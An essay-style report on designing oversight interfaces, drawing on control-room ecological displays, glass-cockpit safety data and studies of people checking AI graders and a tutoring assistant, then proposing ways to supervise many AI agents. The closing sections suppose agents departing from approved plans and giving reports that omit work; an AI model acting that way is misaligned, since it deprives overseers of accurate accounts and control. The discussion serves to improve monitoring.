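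There is only weak evidence to support some managers' hope that a human name will make staff more willing to adopt AI. In the survey, managers whose leaders presented AI as a teammate were more eager to adopt it, but so were those whose leaders presented it as a tool, without the same worries about job security. In the experiment, the label did not significantly change how much managers wanted to use AI.

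Evidence on blame is mixed. One manager told Wiles's team that when an agent called Kevin got something wrong, colleagues said "Kevin made a mistake". But according to *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), pairing an employee with AI can lead people to hold the employee mainly responsible, even when that is unfair. The two findings may be compatible, because managers in Wiles's experiment were dividing up responsibility for documents they had reviewed themselves, and other people could still blame a manager who blames the agent. Either way, a company would do better to decide who is responsible before a mistake happens.

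### A user effect

Wiles and colleagues found that the employee frame affected how people checked an agent's work, but only in some firms. Everyone in the same profession received the same documents, so the study doesn't show that the frame limits what engineers think of building.

Lattice is a better place to look for a designer effect, but the evidence is thin. The company clearly copied the employee record when it could have copied the inventories of software and permissions that computer departments already kept. But Franklin chose the familiar process knowingly and had a commercial reason to. Lattice dropped the plan after three days, so nobody can measure what customers would have lost by using the feature. Records from companies that did build AI employees would be more informative, especially if they showed whether engineers had considered logging model versions or testing every copy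 at once, and why they decided against it.

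## Oversight screens, from copied gauges to the supervision of AI agents

The managers in Wiles's experiment checked documents poorly however the AI was described, so a new label for an AI agent would solve little. They needed a better way to check its work. Designers of control rooms for power stations and chemical plants have long tried to give operators better ways to check automated systems. Automatic controllers run the process most of the time, and operators watch for faults in it without seeing it directly.

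### One gauge for each sensor

A traditional control room has a separate gauge for each quantity a sensor measures. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, call this approach single-sensor-single-indicator. To show its weakness, they imagine a person tying a shoe by typing commands to two robotic arms. Fifteen dials give the position of each lace, each arm and the shoe in three dimensions. The person could, in principle, work out the knot's progress from the dials. But if a lace broke, no dial would show that it had gone slack.

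Kim Vicente, an engineer then at the University of Illinois, and Jens Rasmussen, of Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, warned that computer screens would not fix this by themselves, because a screen can show the same separate readings. Some plants did copy their old displays, including a nuclear plant whose screens were a computerised version of its wall panels. *Evaluating control room interface design and automation in petrochemical operations* describes visits to three refineries with different control systems. None of the systems helped operators make decisions; they supplied data that the operators had to combine themselves.

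A simple gauge can show only what its sensor measures, so the wall panel's form made sense. A computer can also calculate things that no sensor measures, such as whether more heat is entering a tank than leaving it. Once plants had computers, their screens no longer had to copy the gauges.

### The water tank drawn as a funnel

Vicente and Rasmussen called their alternative ecological interface design, after the psychologist James Gibson's work on how people perceive their surroundings. The designer works out which physical laws and limits govern the plant, then draws them as shapes so that an operator can see a relationship instead of calculating it.

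Their example is DURESS, a simulated plant with two water tanks. The operator has to use six valves, two pumps and two heaters to keep one tank at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C while meeting a changing demand for water. Either of two pipelines can feed either tank, so a change meant for one tank can disturb the other. An ordinary diagram would show the plant's goals, its parts and how they connect. The ecological display adds the flows through each pipe and the balances of water and energy.

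The volume *V* of water in a tank changes at the rate d*V*/d*t* = (*W*ᵢ − *W*ₒ)/*ρ*, where *W*ᵢ and *W*ₒ are the masses flowing in and out each minute and *ρ* is the density of water. If 8 kilograms a minute flow in and 5 flow out, the volume rises by about 3 litres a minute. With separate gauges, an operator has to find both flows and subtract one from the other.

The ecological display shows the inflow as a bar along the top and the outflow as a bar along the bottom, with the water level marked on a scale at the side. A line joins the ends of the two bars. If the bars are equal, the line is vertical and the level should hold steady. If the bottom bar is longer, the line slopes, the shape looks like a vessel with a wide outlet, and the level should be falling. The larger the difference between the bars, the faster the level should change.

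This makes some faults visible that no single sensor measures. If the bars are equal but the level is dropping, water must be escaping somewhere other than the measured outlet, so the tank probably has a leak.

The screen needs a second shape for temperature, because temperature depends on both the amount of water and the heat stored in it. If *E* is the energy stored in the water, counted from 0 °C, and *c* is the water's specific heat capacity, the temperature is *E*/(*Vρc*). Doubling the volume at the same energy therefore halves the temperature in °C. On the screen, a diagonal line tilts as the water level changes. Another line runs across from the energy scale to the diagonal, then down to a temperature scale.

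An operator who sees an unexpected temperature can trace the cause through these shapes. If the diagonal has moved, the problem is in the water balance. Otherwise it is in the energy, and the bars show whether the input or the output has changed. The input bar shades the heater and the incoming water differently, which narrows the search further.

The display drops the borrowed gauge but still uses a familiar comparison. Vicente and Rasmussen say that the balances rely on a "funnel metaphor". A funnel suits the task because it behaves like the tank in the way the operator cares about, whereas a picture of a dial only resembles the equipment that the screen replaced.

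With this design, operators can see the balances but must still adjust the valves, pumps and heaters one at a time. The display also shows only the properties its designer thought to include. Vicente and Rasmussen answer that water and energy obey the same laws during a fault as at any other time, so a display based on those laws should remain useful in situations its designer did not foresee.

### Where operators gained and where they didn't

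In *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008) tested three sets of screens with six licensed crews from a boiling water nuclear reactor, using a realistic simulator of the same plant. The first set copied the wall panels, the second was an improved version with some added graphics and trend lines, and the third used ecological displays. Three scenarios involved faults that the plant's written procedures covered, and three involved faults that they did not.

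An expert watched each operator and awarded points for actions that specialists had agreed on beforehand. Operators using the ecological displays scored markedly higher while monitoring for unanticipated faults, before the first alarm sounded. The displays made no difference on the other tasks. The researchers had expected them to help with unfamiliar faults generally, including solving them after the alarm.

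One possible reason for the narrow result is that all three sets had the same alarm screens. Before an alarm, a picture of the balances makes it easier for an operator to notice that something is wrong. After it, the alarm gives operators a place to start, whichever set they use. The sample was also small because the ecological displays covered only the turbine side of the plant. The results concern six operators, each of whom probably used each kind of screen for only one unanticipated fault.

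Other evidence from nuclear plants is mixed. Anokhin (2017) cites research in which ecological displays did not improve operators' awareness of the plant when procedures covered the fault, and a later study in which the displays improved control. *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Supporting Cognitive Activity* reports that operators with an ecological display were faster in more than 80 per cent of cases and made a quarter as many errors. But in some situations they acted late or moved the controls too sharply, and the researchers concluded that the display needed an extra pointer to guide them.

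The ecological displays changed the form of the information but also added information that the copied panels lacked, such as the balances, so the gain may come from the added information rather than from abandoning the copied gauges. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving one group the calculated balances as plain numbers beside the old gauges and another group the same balances as shapes.

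A test at a North American ethylene plant suggests that arranging information better can help even when the display is not built on physical laws. *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (*Chemical Processing*, 2006) compared ten operators who used traditional screens, each filled by a single window, with eleven who used redesigned ones. The new screens showed an overview and the details side by side, kept graphs of important readings in view, and reserved colour for what needed attention.

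| Result in simulated plant upsets | Traditional screens | Redesigned screens |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed before the first alarm | 10% | 48% |
| Dealt with successfully | 70% | 96% |
| Average time to finish | 18.1 minutes | 10.6 minutes |

These differences are large, but the operators were not randomly assigned to the screens. Each group came from a different unit of the plant and used the screens it already knew. The article's author also took part in the project, and the industry consortium behind the redesign had an interest in its success. The figures therefore probably overstate what another plant would gain from changing its screens.

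Lau and colleagues blame the nuclear industry's slow adoption of ecological displays partly on a shortage of realistic tests. In aviation, lock-in is the larger obstacle. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues have designed alternatives to the familiar instruments, including displays that show whether an aircraft can still climb over the ground ahead. But they explain in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (2018) that instruments and pilots' training are so standardised that a new display must at first appear beside the old ones and match their format.

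### Electronic cockpits in light aircraft

Light aircraft changed from round dials to computer screens in a few years. By 2006 more than 90 per cent of new piston-engined light aeroplanes had a "glass cockpit", in which screens combine the flight instruments with navigation, communication and monitoring of the aircraft's systems. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, tested whether glass cockpits made flying safer.

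A study compared 5,516 aircraft with screens and 2,848 similar ones with dials, all built between 2002 and 2006, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *No Measurable Improvement*. By the end of 2008, these aircraft had had 266 accidents, 62 of them fatal. In 2006 and 2007 the two groups had almost the same overall accident rate, 3.71 per 100,000 flight hours with screens and 3.77 with dials, according to Plane & Pilot. But the fatal accident rate was 1.03 with screens and 0.43 with dials.

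That does not show that the screens caused deaths, because the fatal rates rest on small numbers and the two groups of aircraft were used differently. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to the aviation regulator, explains that flying schools used more of the aircraft with dials. Their accidents often happened during take-off or landing, at fairly low speeds. Aircraft with screens made longer trips and spent more time flying on instruments, when accidents are more likely to be fatal. However, their pilots were more experienced, and the NTSB found no significant improvement in safety overall.

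The screens may also have given pilots better information in the situations where they needed it least. AOPA, an American pilots' association, examined accidents from 2001 to 2010 and found that most happened in daylight and good visibility. It also said pilots may struggle to read the screens quickly while flying close to an airport.

The old dials also had an advantage that designers could easily miss, which was that one reading could fail without the others. A pitot tube is a small tube that faces the airflow and is used to measure airspeed. If it gets blocked in an aircraft with dials, the pilot loses the airspeed reading. Before an accident in New Mexico in April 2007, a blocked tube removed the airspeed, altitude and rate of climb from an electronic display that combined them. The screen showed that the air data computer had failed, but not why, or whether the pilot could fix it.

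Training may explain some of the disappointing result. The regulator did not include questions about electronic displays in its written tests for pilots or require training on each model, although the models differed. The study also compared dials with screens in general, without separating screens that copied dials from screens of a new design. It shows that replacing dials with screens did not make flying measurably safer, but it can't show whether a different screen design would have done so.

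### Twelve graders and an AI's marks

People who supervise AI can fall into old habits, much as designers do. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops with 12 people who had marked students' work in psychology or computer science. An OpenAI model had marked two exercises with 41 answers each. Participants had 20 minutes to check its marks, about 15 seconds per answer, using printed answers and a sample solution.

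Most participants started by marking the answers again and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon realised that they couldn't finish this way and that it saved no work. One said that "because of the formatting of the answers, I reverted to old habits". The printed test papers looked like the ones they had always marked, which made it easy to forget that their job was now to find where the AI went wrong.

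The participants then designed their own screens on paper. Two of the four groups left out buttons to accept or reject each mark and included only a button to finish the whole task. Another idea was to have the overseer find errors first and correct them later, to avoid slipping back into marking. All the groups sorted or filtered the answers to bring important ones to the top, such as unusual answers and those given no marks or full marks.

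Filtering saves time, but an overseer may choose a filter for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. One participant looked for marks that were too generous and felt bad about taking them away. Another looked for marks that were too low, reasoning that an undeserved point did a student no harm. Each approach leaves errors in the other direction unchecked. Some participants wanted to begin where the AI was least confident, which would work only if the AI was usually less confident when it was wrong.

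Some groups replaced the exam format with another borrowed form. The two psychology groups gave the AI a character, in one case a penguin that danced when a good answer appeared. They hoped to feel less alone and to discuss the AI's decisions as they would with a colleague. Faas and colleagues warn that such features may make overseers less impartial. In Wiles's experiment, managers at some firms accepted less responsibility when the AI was presented as an employee.

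The workshops make a user effect plausible, but they did not test it. Everyone saw the same layout, so the habit of re-marking may have come from the participants' experience or from the instruction to check whether the marks were valid. The researchers did not count the errors people found, and nobody tried the paper designs on real work. A test could give two groups the same marks to check, with accept buttons for only one group, and count the errors each group caught.

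### Eight tutors and a learning assistant

A year later, some of the same researchers studied a real oversight job over a whole semester in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026). The 159 students on a university statistics course discussed exercises with an AI assistant, and eight tutors each had to read at least five of these conversations a week and write comments on how the assistant had behaved. The researchers attended 12 weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

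The tutors reviewed conversations after they had ended. The researchers contrast this with approving every output, which makes the person a gate. They argue that "a gate passed as a matter of routine" provides no oversight at all, and many users of approval prompts do approve them routinely. Reviewing later also let the tutors skip most of the 2,493 interactions, which they could never have followed as they happened.

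A sample can find common faults but is slow to find rare ones. Suppose one conversation in 100 contains a serious error. If the eight tutors read a total of 40 random conversations in a week, they have about a 33 per cent chance of seeing at least one error. Over 12 weeks the chance rises to about 99 per cent, but by then some students in the unread conversations will have received bad advice.

After six weeks the tutors described the work as boring and repetitive. They also didn't know whether their comments changed anything, and the lecturer had in fact not yet used them to alter the assistant. In week nine the researchers changed the interface in five ways and the assistant in one:

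- A filter let tutors choose conversations by features such as length.
- Tutors could save a conversation for later.
- They could share one with the other tutors, with a comment.
- They received feedback on their own comments.
- They could send a message to a student.
- The researchers rewrote the assistant's instructions to reflect the tutors' comments, telling it to explain context more briefly and give less away in its hints.

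Tutors liked the filter and the sharing page most. Seven of the eight rated their sense of mastery higher afterwards, and the other's rating did not change. But the work remained repetitive, and they still doubted that their comments mattered. Although they liked the sharing page, all but one rated the task's sociability the same or lower than before. The researchers think the page may have made them notice how little contact the job offered.

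The filter was popular but could weaken oversight. Tutors used it to pick conversations that interested them, which may well have kept them attentive. But a sample chosen this way can't show how often the assistant makes mistakes, and dull conversations may contain errors too. The software could add a few random conversations to each tutor's selection.

Better screens could not settle what the assistant was supposed to do. Tutors disagreed about what counted as good behaviour, and one noticed that he had judged the same thing in opposite ways in two conversations. The researchers conclude that an interface can display a standard or help people discuss one, but somebody with authority has to choose it. Without a standard, nobody can count the errors a tutor has missed.

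Eight tutors used the new features for about three weeks, and the researchers did not measure errors found or time spent, so the study is weak evidence of what any one feature achieved, though good evidence of what the job was like. Only the rewritten instructions directly addressed the tutors' main complaint, by letting them see that their comments had an effect, and they changed the assistant as well as the screen.

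### Plans, summaries and many agents at once

An agent's supervisor can check its plan before it starts, watch for departures from the plan while it works, or read an account of what it did. Managers already review plans and read reports when they supervise staff. Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than single commands, so people seem to pay attention to at least the plan review, which is borrowed from management. Their rejections don't show how many mistakes they caught, because people also reject sound plans when they change their minds.

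Plans also make it easier to supervise several agents. Suppose one person oversees 20 agents, each agent does five jobs a day, and judging a plan takes three minutes. Approving every action would take 44 hours a day. Judging the plans would take five, leaving three hours of an eight-hour day to check what the agents did.

That check matters because an agent can depart from an approved plan. The supervisor's screen could list only these departures. If the plan was to read the invoice folder and write one report, the screen would show nothing while the agent did so, but would flag an attempt to open the payroll. The software would have to take the list from its own log, not from the agent's report. The method also needs a specific plan, because almost any action fits a plan to "tidy up the project".

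Summaries could save more time, but they can hide errors. The tutors in the 2026 study wanted to group similar conversations and comment on each group once. Faas and colleagues add that software could summarise the groups, provided the summaries are accurate. A summary based on the agent's own report would leave out whatever the report left out. It may also become a single point of failure, like the electronic cockpit that lost three readings at once. Each line of a summary should therefore link to the record behind it, and the supervisor should open some of those records at random.

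Under ecological design, a screen would show the limits that the work must obey as well as the agent's account of the work. Paperwork has a few rules that resemble the water balance. In an invented example, an agent receives 500 invoices in a week, pays 430 and sends 45 back with questions. A screen that drew these as flows in and out would show 25 invoices unaccounted for, even if the agent reported that the work was complete. The supervisor could see the same balance for 20 agents without reading 20 reports, and look closely only where the flows didn't match.

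The idea will not carry over completely, because most mistakes an agent can make break no such rule. The balance would still look perfect if all 430 payments went to the wrong suppliers. A bad mark on an essay or misleading advice to a student changes no total, so somebody who understands the subject still has to read some of the work. A plant also changes slowly enough for its operator to intervene, whereas an agent can send hundreds of payments before anyone looks at the screen. The display would help most if the agent had to wait before taking steps nobody could undo.

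An experiment could test this by planting errors in a week of agents' work. One group of supervisors would see the agents' messages in a familiar inbox, a second would see the same inbox with unmatched totals and departures from the plan listed beside it, and a third would see only the lists. Comparing the errors caught and the time taken would show whether any gain came from the added information or from giving up the inbox.
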